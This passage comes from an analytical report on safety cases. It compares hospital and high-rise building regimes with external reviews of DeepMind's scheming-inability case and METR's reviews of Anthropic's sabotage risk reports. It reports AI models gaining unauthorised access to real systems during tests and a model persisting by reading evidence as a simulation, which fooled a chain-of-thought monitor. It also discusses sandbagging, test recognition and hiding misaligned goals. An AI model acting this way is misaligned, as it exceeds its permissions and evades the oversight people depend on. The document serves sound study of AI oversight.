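Clinical teams at every site found hazards they could not remove, commonly understaffing, but also computer systems that did not work together and delays in discharging patients. The teams often relied on training and new procedures instead, which are weaker protection than redesigning the system. According to the observation notes, members of one team left some of the changes they wanted unwritten because they knew the changes were impossible. Readers of their safety case could not have known that the team had considered those changes.

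Passing a problem up to the hospital board did not always help, because a board cannot by itself fix a staff shortage or make other organisations accept patients sooner. Some senior leaders still found a safety case easier to act on than the quality data they usually received. Others could not see what it added to the hospital's risk register, its existing list of known risks and planned responses.

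The senior leaders also had too little money to address both the possible harms identified in a safety case and the harms described in incident reports, which had already happened and could happen again. They could easily put the incidents first. One leader compared this to local councils that wait for a death before they pay for a pedestrian crossing.

Giving incidents priority over predicted hazards has some merit, because an incident proves that a hazard is real, whereas a prediction may be wrong. But a safety case is meant to deal with hazards before they hurt anyone, so an organisation that acts only on incidents gets little from writing one.

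Leaders also worried that safety cases would distort their priorities. Boards have a legal duty to act on safety risks that staff reveal to them, so money might go to a pathway with a safety case when a more dangerous pathway without one needed it more. One leader feared paying for "a perfect patch in one part of the system". Writing a safety case for every pathway would avoid the imbalance, but another leader pointed out that a hospital could end up with hundreds of them that nobody read.

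### What the hospital study could not measure

Liberati and colleagues could not establish whether patients became safer, partly because the data on care and its results were too poor. They also studied only hospitals in the programme, so they could not compare them with hospitals that gave a care pathway the same attention without writing a safety case.

Participants were most enthusiastic about mapping the pathway and searching it for hazards, both of which a hospital could do without writing a safety case. The interviews cannot show whether expecting to write one made the search more thorough. This evidence gives stronger support for borrowing the hazard analysis than for borrowing the written safety case.

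The study also doesn't show what would have happened if a regulator could have rejected the documents. Leaders might have felt more pressure to act, but teams might have been less frank. High-rise housing provides some evidence on what a regulator changes.

### High-rise buildings in England

After the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022, which set up a new regulator for high-rise housing. Whoever is legally responsible for an occupied high-rise must assess the risks of spreading fire and structural failure and take all reasonable steps to control them. When the regulator calls a building in, they must apply for a building assessment certificate and submit a safety case report, as Chambers' *A year of transition for the Building Safety Regulator* explains.

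Most applicants have failed. The Building Safety Regulator reported its results up to August 2025 in written evidence to Parliament. *Buildings* (Dixon, 2025), a minister's written answer, gave the figures for the start of December. The latest detailed count, from May 2026, comes from a freedom-of-information release reproduced by Brocade (2026), a company that publishes guidance for building managers.

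| Date | Applications decided | Approved | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | 346 | 78 | 268 | 77% |
| 1 December 2025 | 614 | 166 | 448 | 73% |
| May 2026 | 1,012 | 354 | 658 | 65% |

These are running totals, and they imply that the regulator refused about 53% of the applications it decided between December and May. Inside Housing's *BSR changing approach to building assessment certificates after two-thirds refused* quotes the regulator as saying it had refused 66% so far in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the 53%. Applicants may have been improving, but the published figures don't show whether they were.

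The refusal rate also doesn't measure how often safety cases fail. The certificate covers other duties, such as involving residents and reporting incidents, so an owner with a sound safety case report could still be refused. The regulator began with the tallest buildings and those with particular dangers, such as combustible cladding, and their safety may be harder to demonstrate than that of the thousands still waiting.

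However, the reasons the Building Safety Regulator gave Parliament do concern the substance of a safety case. Some applicants had not properly assessed the risks to their building, and a small number had not considered structural failure at all. Others could not show that they were taking all reasonable steps to manage the risks they had identified.

Each refused applicant receives an explanation, but the regulator said in response to an information request that it does not track reasons for refusal, so nobody can say how common each fault is. After 658 refusals, the owners still waiting have no published list of the most common mistakes. An AI regulator could avoid this with little effort by recording the reasons for every refusal in fixed categories from the start.

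Nurses and landlords both found it easier to record their activities than to argue that the result was safe. In 2026 the regulator said refusals often occur because applicants concentrate on complying with a process instead of managing safety effectively, according to Inside Housing. Cascade Risk's *What the early refusal rates tell us about safety cases* similarly criticises reports that list systems, inspections and policies without explaining how the building could fail. Cascade Risk sells help with writing such reports, so it has an interest in finding them poor, but its description closely matches the hospital documents. Since two such different groups made the same mistake, AI developers should expect to find it in their own first drafts.

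Inexperience explains only part of the problem. In Brocade's figures, companies run by residents, many of them volunteers, won approval in fewer than one in five decided cases. Local authorities, which employ professional housing staff, did hardly better, winning approval in 36 of 182. Social housing providers won approval about half the time. Brocade suggests the age and complexity of the buildings, and the order in which the regulator took them, account for some of the gap.

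The regulator struggled too. Assessments took twice as long as it had expected, and Dixon put the average cost of a decision at £23,084. At that rate, assessing each of the 13,075 buildings registered in August 2025 once would cost about £300 million. In July 2026 the regulator announced that it would call in new buildings only when necessary while it worked out a better process, with simpler criteria and more help for residents' companies.

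### Whether the buildings became safer

The regulator says the certificate process uncovered serious deficiencies in some buildings and led several agencies to intervene. That is a useful intermediate outcome, although the regulator is describing its own work and gives no count. In 2025 it called the early data from its evaluation "generally positive" and promised to publish the results later. It has not reported whether fires or structural failures became rarer, and both are too infrequent for such a new scheme to show a change.

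Approval rates are a poor substitute for the false-pass rate. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) covers a separate approval, which owners need before they start building work. The regulator approved 32% of applications to repair existing buildings in November 2025, and 93% in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026. Applicants may have improved, or the regulator may have helped them more or become less strict. To find out, someone would have to re-examine a sample of the approved projects, which would also give a first estimate of the false-pass rate.

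The regulator's most detailed account of a danger averted also comes from outside the safety case process. During final checks on a new building, a fire engineer from the London Fire Brigade found several failures in the fire safety systems. The regulator refused to let residents move in until the developer had corrected them. The engineer found them by inspecting the building, and a reviewer with only the developer's paperwork could easily have missed them. Independent testing is the equivalent of that inspection for an AI model.

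Slow review can cause harm. In October 2025, 869 existing buildings were waiting for approval of planned work, and 271 of them needed repairs to their external cladding (Apps, 2025, *Why are hundreds of existing buildings stuck waiting for approval*). In one building, panels had fallen from the walls, and the owner had waited 11 months for permission to make them safe. A House of Lords committee supported the extra scrutiny but warned that delays were leaving people in unsafe buildings for longer (FIA, 2025, *Building Safety Regulator Delays “unacceptable” Asserts House of Lords Committee*). These delays were in approving building work, not in reviewing safety case reports, but an AI regulator that insisted on approving every change could similarly delay the repair of a faulty safeguard.

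### Whether AI developers are better placed

Hospitals and building owners had trouble with the same four things: the skill of the people writing safety cases, the supply of competent reviewers, the power to act on findings, and access to data. Neither field has shown that getting all four right makes anyone safer, but it is fairly clear that a safety case is worth much less when one of them is missing.

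AI developers can probably find skilled authors if they want to, since they have far more money than a hospital ward and their researchers are used to presenting evidence. But the clinicians knew their pathways well, and that did not enable them to write a convincing argument for safety. Liberati and colleagues point out that trained safety engineers design the controls in the industries where these methods began. An AI developer that leaves the work to its model-testing team should expect plenty of results and little explanation of why they are good enough. Like the hospitals, it will also have trouble defining the system's boundaries, because customers can connect a model to software the developer has never seen. Experienced safety engineers would help with the argument, although they would have to learn how AI models fail.

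Competent reviewers are harder to find. The hospital programme had no outside body with the power to reject a case. The building regulator had that power and could draw on established professions, such as fire and structural engineering, yet it took an average of five to six weeks to assemble a team for each building work application. AI has no comparable pool of reviewers, and many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that make them. Apollo Research's study of one kind of risk at OpenAI occupies six people for four months, so reviews that thorough can cover only a few important decisions. AI developers are further from meeting this condition than the other three.

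AI developers clearly have more power to act than hospitals do. A hospital can't close its emergency department for a year while it redesigns a pathway, but an AI company can hold back a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or restrict who uses a model. But the people who write the safety case may have no more say over the release date than the clinicians had over staffing. The veto that OpenAI has proposed for senior managers addresses this, though it will remain unproven until one of them uses it.

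Developers will also face the hospital leaders' dilemma, perhaps in a sharper form. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had an incident to investigate and repair, which takes staff who could otherwise study harms that have never occurred. Hospitals could at least use past incidents to decide which predictions deserved attention. For the most serious harms that people fear from AI, there may be no earlier incident to learn from, and a developer that waited for one would act too late. Some risks are also outside any single company's control, such as a competitor releasing an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

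Developers have better data than hospitals in some respects, because they can repeat a test thousands of times and keep detailed logs of how their own staff use a model. They know much less about harm after release, especially once people have downloaded a model and run it on their own computers. The larger problem is outsiders' access to records. In 2024 the new building regulator took over 50 unfinished high-rises after one private inspection firm collapsed and another failed to register with it. The regulator could not obtain years of construction records and had to do a great deal of work to establish whether the buildings met the standards. An outside reviewer of an AI safety case also depends on the developer for records, so the two need to agree on access to test data and logs before the review begins.

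## What reviews of frontier AI safety cases have found

Outside reviewers have examined several frontier AI safety documents, with very different access to the developers' records. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming inability case worked almost entirely from the published paper. Anthropic has shown an outside reviewer unredacted drafts of its risk reports and answered detailed questions about them. Both sets of reviewers found serious weaknesses in the arguments, but neither concluded that the developer's model was too dangerous to use.

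### The argument DeepMind made and how outsiders reviewed it

DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming comes down to two statements:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances, such as how people oversee it) and the stealth of a highly skilled human.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or the other, judging by its results on practice tasks.

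If the model turned out to be situationally aware despite the test results, the case could still rest on its lack of stealth. But the case has no fallback if severe harm doesn't require both abilities, so a reviewer who refutes that premise can reject the case without disputing any test result.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, report what happened when six people reviewed the argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the intended meaning of the top-level claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team relied on public documents. It worked in this order:

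1. The reviewers read up on safety cases and on Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging them.
2. Each reviewer read DeepMind's paper independently and noted concerns.
3. The team examined the scope and purpose of the case and the decision it was meant to support, and checked its structure and logic.
4. They built a model of the system that the case was about.
5. They brainstormed ways in which the system could cause severe harm and worked out four of them in detail.
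6. They weighed the evidence and looked for counter-examples to the premises.
7. They wrote three counter-cases.

### What the reviewers found

The first problem was that DeepMind's claim was unclear. Its paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" meant the bare language model or the model with tools, long-term memory and safeguards attached.

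DeepMind's safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by one research team or by all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. A model that helps a few researchers write code has far fewer chances to do damage than one that edits software for billions of phones. Without knowing which DeepMind meant, nobody can judge whether the evidence is strong enough.

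Barrett and colleagues also wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid. This model is safe because it lacks certain abilities, but DeepMind will be trying to build some of them into later models, since situational awareness makes an AI product more useful.

The reviewers' most damaging finding is about DeepMind's argument on stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind labelled its support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. They then looked for cases where people had caused great harm without any stealth.

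In two incidents, someone with privileged access made one bad change and the ordinary controls failed to stop it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

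The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike counts as a counter-example. Both events were accidents, whereas DeepMind's case is about deliberate harm, but accidents are still relevant. If an honest mistake can pass every check, a harmful change disguised as one may pass too, and disguising it need not take exceptional skill. This one counter-example is enough to show that the premise needs more than a paragraph of support.

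The reviewers weighed the test results by asking, for each claim, whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They rated the stealth results as moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but as weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth where Google uses it. The ratings for situational awareness followed the same pattern.

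The ratings drop because a model that is capable of stealth may still fail a stealth test. It may lack the right tools, or it may fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers considered putting numbers on these comparisons but decided against reporting them, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did the exercise found it a useful discipline but made little direct use of the results.

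The counter-cases developed the strongest objections into separate arguments. One was that the tests could not establish that the dangerous abilities were absent, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging and partly because tests observe only behaviour. Another was that the comparison with human employees was flawed because an AI works faster and in many copies that may all fail in the same way, and the people checking its output get tired or come to trust it too much. The last was that testing the product can never be sufficient. Aviation and nuclear regulators also want evidence about the organisation and process that produced it, which DeepMind's case did not include.

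DeepMind had anticipated some of this. According to Barrett and colleagues, it listed several defeaters, including some about human oversight, and recognised that a model might get around that oversight. It called these doubts important but expected the case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the size of the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers still praised DeepMind's paper as unusually explicit for a public safety justification, partly because it listed defeaters. Most developers have not published enough for anyone to criticise in this way.

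### How far to trust the DeepMind review

The review shows that six outsiders with a published paper can find important faults, but not that their method, Assurance 2.0, was responsible. No second team read the same paper carefully without the method, so there is no way to tell what it added. Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, also helped to create Assurance 2.0, which is a reason for someone else to run that comparison.

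Some of the team had never worked on safety cases before. They may have missed things an experienced assessor would have caught, or such reviews may need less specialised labour than people fear. We can't tell which from one review. The team also set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, following Leveson's advice on countering confirmation bias. Reviewers with that aim will find objections to almost any document, and the study didn't test them on a sound safety case to measure how many of their objections were false alarms.

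The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or had written it as a research exercise. A research paper need not include a full hazard analysis or evidence about company processes, so those omissions count against DeepMind only if it used the document to support a release. The CrowdStrike example and the weak support for the oversight premise are faults in the reasoning either way.

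Barrett and colleagues spent part of their four person-months reconstructing things DeepMind might already have had, such as a model of the system and an analysis of how harm could occur. They write that with closer contact, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing material. Four person-months may therefore be too high an estimate for finding a fatal flaw, but it is probably too low for a complete review, since theirs included only one round of comments and no reply from the developer.

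### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Reviewers with better access can check facts as well as reasoning. The best documented example is the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic's report covered sabotage, which Anthropic defines as misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. It concluded that this risk was very low, though not completely negligible, for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

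Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by its internal stress-testing team and sample data from its tests. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, then tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It had done only one interview by the time it published.

One of those assumptions turned out to be doubtful. Developers look for bad intentions partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down but still have them. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Readers of the public version could not have found the error in this claim, but when METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might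 not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review lists three significant and nine minor, some of them new. The review's effects were mostly on Anthropic's document. Anthropic (2025) describes its edits as "clarifying the situation as it existed rather than introducing new safeguards". The closest it came to a change in practice was to suggest steps to reduce the training pressure on future models, which METR called promising.

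METR agreed that the sabotage risk was low. But it thought that Opus 4 could in theory reason towards misaligned goals without writing anything suspicious, and that the model might recognise tests and behave better in them. It also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, so that statements like "we found no concerning incidents" would carry more weight.

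The next report concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public when METR began its review on 11 February 2026. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it makes two major objections.

METR criticised Anthropic's safety case for Opus 4.6 on two points. Anthropic relied on artificial test scenarios without studying in depth whether the model recognised them as tests, and it had little evidence of what the model could not do. Its main evidence on the second point was a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that, within three months, Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought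 the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

METR sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. It also moved from mostly agreeing to agreeing that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own. But METR repeated both major objections in its review of the revised report, and it was still "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The week of editing fixed unclear passages, but better evidence about the model would have required new experiments.

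### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR could accept the conclusion despite being uncertain about a main claim because it had evidence of its own. METR (2026) acknowledged that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Relying on such evidence is a reasonable way to estimate risk but a poor way to test a safety case, because someone deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have evidence from its public use.

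The gap was wider in May, when METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research. This part covers the risk that a model could take over research and development in some field, with catastrophic results. Anthropic rated the risk as very low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this rating, even with Anthropic's planned corrections. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the rating because evidence since the release, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not do such research.

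In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This may be the most practically important disagreement in the series, because a developer that sets a threshold in advance is supposed to take more care once a model crosses it, even if the immediate danger is small.

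| Review | Subject | View of the conclusion | View of the argument or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | Mostly adequate, with three significant issues |
| METR, March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Significant issues in several places; uncertain about one of four key claims |
| METR, May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Agreed, using later evidence | Inadequate |
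| METR, November 2026 | Automated research by the models of July 2026 | Agreed that catastrophic risk was low | Plausible that the models had crossed the early warning threshold |

The fourth column contains the assessments of Anthropic's reports as safety cases, and these do not show steady improvement. A policymaker who reads only the third column will think the reports passed every time. METR judged every model it reviewed to be low-risk, so its four agreements are little evidence of its ability to stop the release of a dangerous one.

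METR's independence is real but limited. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March review. It had the same right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter METR review in October based only on the internal report. The harsh May review suggests that Anthropic tolerates criticism, but the veto still matters because outsiders might not learn of a review the company had blocked.

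Giving reviewers more access has also not made their reviews easier for others to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. The public has to take the reasoning behind those conclusions largely on trust, much as the Ministry of Defence took QinetiQ's word on the Nimrod, though METR at least says what kind of evidence is missing.

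### When an incident counts against a safety case

Events in the summer of 2026 tested several companies' safety claims. Before comparing those claims with what happened, it helps to return to the hypothetical model M. The claim in its safety case was that M does not enable untrained people to break into a waterworks' control systems.

If M helps an amateur break into a bank, that doesn't refute the safety case, which made no claim about banks. A regulator who had approved M for general sale because of that case would have been wrong to base a broad decision on a narrow claim. If M instead helps the amateur get into the water works by tricking an employee into revealing a password, the top-level claim is false, because it covered every way in. The narrower claim about break-ins "by technical means" would still have been true.

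An incident can also weaken the support for the top-level claim without disproving it. If investigators found that the practice tasks had been far easier than real break-ins, people could lose confidence in the case without seeing an attack on a water works. This is the most useful way to look at Anthropic's incidents.

### Anthropic's claims and the incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was deliberately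 given internet access. In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident of its own, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

None of these incidents contradicts Anthropic's top-level claims, which were about catastrophic outcomes, because the incidents were serious but not catastrophic. The Opus 4.6 report listed eight routes to harm, including undermining safety research, planting weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of future models and escaping to operate independently. A model that attacks an unrelated organisation while trying to finish an assigned exercise does not fit any of them well.

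That gap remained after the incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the August 2026 Risk Report has almost the same eight pathways, and he finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. He accepts that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own to qualify. But a reader who wants to know whether a company's models might attack a third party needs a claim about that, which a low rating for catastrophic risk doesn't provide.

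In its earlier reports, Anthropic described the kind of misbehaviour that later came to light but underestimated how far it would go. The report on Opus 4.6 disclosed unauthorised emails and "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal use, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In its later risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles and that its cybersecurity skills made it better at doing so. An attentive reader in spring 2026 could have combined those two facts and worried about roughly what later emerged.

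The incidents weaken the supporting claims, above all the claim that Anthropic's tests would reveal serious misalignment. In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". METR had warned in March that Opus 4.6 might be misaligned in ways the tests had missed, some perhaps worse than those already known. It takes little evidence to support a warning that something "might" exist, and the incidents Anthropic has studied most closely involved other models. Still, no other outside reviewer's objection on record has come closer to being supported by later events.

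The January incident also weakens one of METR's reasons for agreeing. It happened before METR began its review of Opus 4.6, and neither METR nor Anthropic knew about it. METR's statement about weeks without major incidents was about public use, so it remains true as far as anyone knows. But how much a lack of known incidents shows depends on how thorough the search was, as METR argued in 2025 when it asked for better incident records. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 test transcripts and missed the January case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million and found no others as serious. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on outside organisations' websites in October, which it regards as less serious.

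The evidence was more favourable to claims about safeguards. The models were running without the cyber protections that Anthropic puts on its released products, so the incidents are not evidence that those protections fail. Anthropic said in July that its guardrails would have blocked the behaviour, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later tested this and reported that the filters on one of its released models would have stopped all three of the original incidents. The company ran that test itself, on cases it already knew about.

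A different safeguard failed the same exercise. Anthropic's monitors read a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the incident that worries the company most, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that claim as true. Any safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning now has to address this defeater.

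The incidents are also relevant to DeepMind's premise about stealth, even though they involved another company's models. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, yet the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The incidents don't refute the premise, because the harm fell far short of what DeepMind calls "severe". But they make it harder to believe that a model would need great skill at sabotage to act without permission and escape notice.

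### How Anthropic changed its rating

On 25 June, five weeks before the first disclosure, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to describe the alignment risk as "very low" instead of "low". By mid-August the company had raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

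Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", in a passage quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but that it had chosen the higher rating because of increased uncertainty. The system card for its next models gives the same explanation. Anthropic deserves credit for moving the rating in the less flattering direction. But if the argument supports one rating and the company publishes another, the argument did not determine the rating. "Low" and "very low" are therefore best read as the judgement of people who have seen the evidence, not as results that readers could derive from the report.

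Anthropic also changed its account of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun parts of the worst incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous, and the researchers concluded that it had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. METR has begun its own investigation, with access to transcripts and staff. Until METR reports, the explanation comes from the company whose models were responsible, and that company's first account was too favorable to the models.

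There is much less to compare for OpenAI. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but it is not known to have published a risk report or safety case that made a claim about how those agents would behave in testing. Its guidelines on safety cases for training came more than two months later. The attack therefore contradicts no safety case that OpenAI is known to have published, but this is not to the company's credit. Anthropic and DeepMind published claims precise enough for outsiders to criticise, and they have received most of the criticism. Barrett and colleagues worried that their own review might discourage developers from publishing safety cases at all, and comparing how the three companies have fared could also discourage them.

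## Which safety case practices are worth importing

A safety case combines practices that a developer can adopt separately, and evidence for one of them is little help in judging the others. The hospital teams, for example, searched for hazards well but made poor arguments for safety.

The table ranks ten practices by how much a frontier AI developer is likely to gain from each for the effort it takes. It uses the grades applied earlier to the established industries. The order is a judgement, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably move most items by a place or two.

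| Rank | Practice | Best evidence | Grade | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hazard analysis before the argument | Hospital teams found hidden hazards and could fix many others | Documented case | People look only where they expect danger |
| 2 | Deliberate search for defeaters | The CERN study; two reviewers who read the same three safety cases | Documented case | Authors record only doubts they can answer |
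| 3 | External review with real access | METR's questions exposed a doubtful statement by Anthropic | Documented case | The developer decides what reviewers see |
| 4 | Precise claim with scope and expiry conditions | An unclear claim held up the DeepMind review | Documented case for clarity; none for expiry | The author narrows the claim until it is true but useless |
| 5 | Monitoring and incident feedback | Incidents led Anthropic to raise a risk rating | Documented case | People mistake a quiet record for a safe one |
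| 6 | Starting during development and maintaining in use | Specialists' views, with the Nimrod as a warning | Expert opinion | The document stops matching the system |
| 7 | Evidence about the organisation and its processes | Specialists' views | Expert opinion | Compliance takes the place of safety |
| 8 | Reusable argument templates | Two trials by the templates' own authors | Documented case | Authors fill in boxes without thinking |
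| 9 | Graphical notation | Several experiments with mixed results | Controlled experiment | Readers need training to follow it |
| 10 | Numerical confidence scores | One student experiment on how to combine confidence | Controlled experiment, on a side issue | Guesses produce a precise-looking number |

Nobody has compared accident rates with and without any of these practices. The two that researchers have studied in controlled experiments come last, because a well-run experiment that finds little benefit is a reason to devote few resources to a practice. Even a single documented case in which reviewers caught a real error can be a reason to devote more.

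### Hazard analysis before the argument

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm. A team lists the hazards, removes those it can, and makes the others less likely or less severe. Someone with authority then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety argument should rest on this work, so the work has to come first.

The hospital programme provides the best evidence, because its hazard analysis proved useful even though none of its teams wrote a convincing safety case.

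It fails when people search only where they expect danger, as the Nimrod's engineers did. AI developers may have a similar habit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from established risk management. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and their frameworks tended to start from fixed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and at least one company, Anthropic, has since replaced its framework. But Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits the pattern, because the incidents that came to light that summer poorly matched the routes to harm in its risk report on Opus 4.6.

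The developer of M, the invented model in the water-works example, could search for hazards before designing any tests. It would bring together its own testers, a water engineer and someone who has investigated real break-ins, and ask them how an amateur might get in. The stolen password would probably come up within the hour. For each route, the developer would record whether it had removed, reduced or accepted the hazard, and who made that decision.

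### A deliberate search for defeaters

In a search for defeaters, someone goes through the safety case claim by claim and writes down reasons to doubt each one. The aim is to find ways the argument could be wrong, whereas hazard analysis looks for ways the system could cause harm. The author then answers each doubt, changes the system or the argument to address it, or leaves it visibly open. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that two people reviewed separate branches of the argument and then criticised each other's work.

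The CERN study showed that a skilled team can produce doubts that experts take seriously. An older study gives some idea of how many doubts one person will miss. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, describes a mid-2000s review in which two of them independently looked for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. These covered flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, European air traffic management as a whole, and storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay.

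After comparing notes, the two reviewers agreed on 45 faults, but only eight of these were on both reviewers' original lists. In the case about vertical distance, one marked 15 faults and the other 18, for a total of 29 different faults. These figures understate their agreement, because one reviewer stopped marking an error that kept recurring. But that error belongs to a single category, and none of the 13 faults they found outside that category appeared on both lists.

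The reviewers did not object to everything. In the waste-storage case, one found no faults and the other found three, but they later agreed that one of the three was sound reasoning. Greenwell and colleagues had only two reviewers and did not set out to measure agreement, but their figures suggest that a single reader is weak protection against faulty reasoning.

They then compiled a checklist of 33 common errors. One is arguing from ignorance, for example concluding that no other hazards exist because nobody has evidence of any, without describing a search for them. They also planned controlled trials in which some students and engineers would review arguments with the checklist and others without it. They do not seem to have published any results, so the checklist is a sensible idea whose benefit has not been measured.

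*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives more recent examples, about small drones. One is the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went without trouble. A drone that fails on one flight in 50 would still have about a 13% chance of completing 100 flights without a failure. A clean set of test transcripts can mislead AI developers in the same way.

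The usual failure is that authors write down only the doubts they already know how to answer. It should help to give the job to someone who gains nothing from the release, and to keep a record that others can inspect. *Defeater Cards* (2026) sets out a form for recording each doubt. A card for the stolen password would name the claim under threat, that the developer has listed every way into the water works. It would also state who raised the doubt and what they know about such systems, when the problem could arise, what the developer has done about it, and what risk is left.

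### External review with real access

Outside reviewers can question assumptions that everyone in a company shares, and with access to records they can also check facts. The clearest example is METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report, which exposed a doubtful statement about training.

Reviewers who lack access tend to waste their time. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which is mainly about automating reviews, says that case authors may assume reviewers know the system as well as its developers do. The reviewers then have to work out the argument from the documents, and may end up commenting on the presentation instead of the content. DeepMind's reviewers spent part of their four person-months working out the argument.

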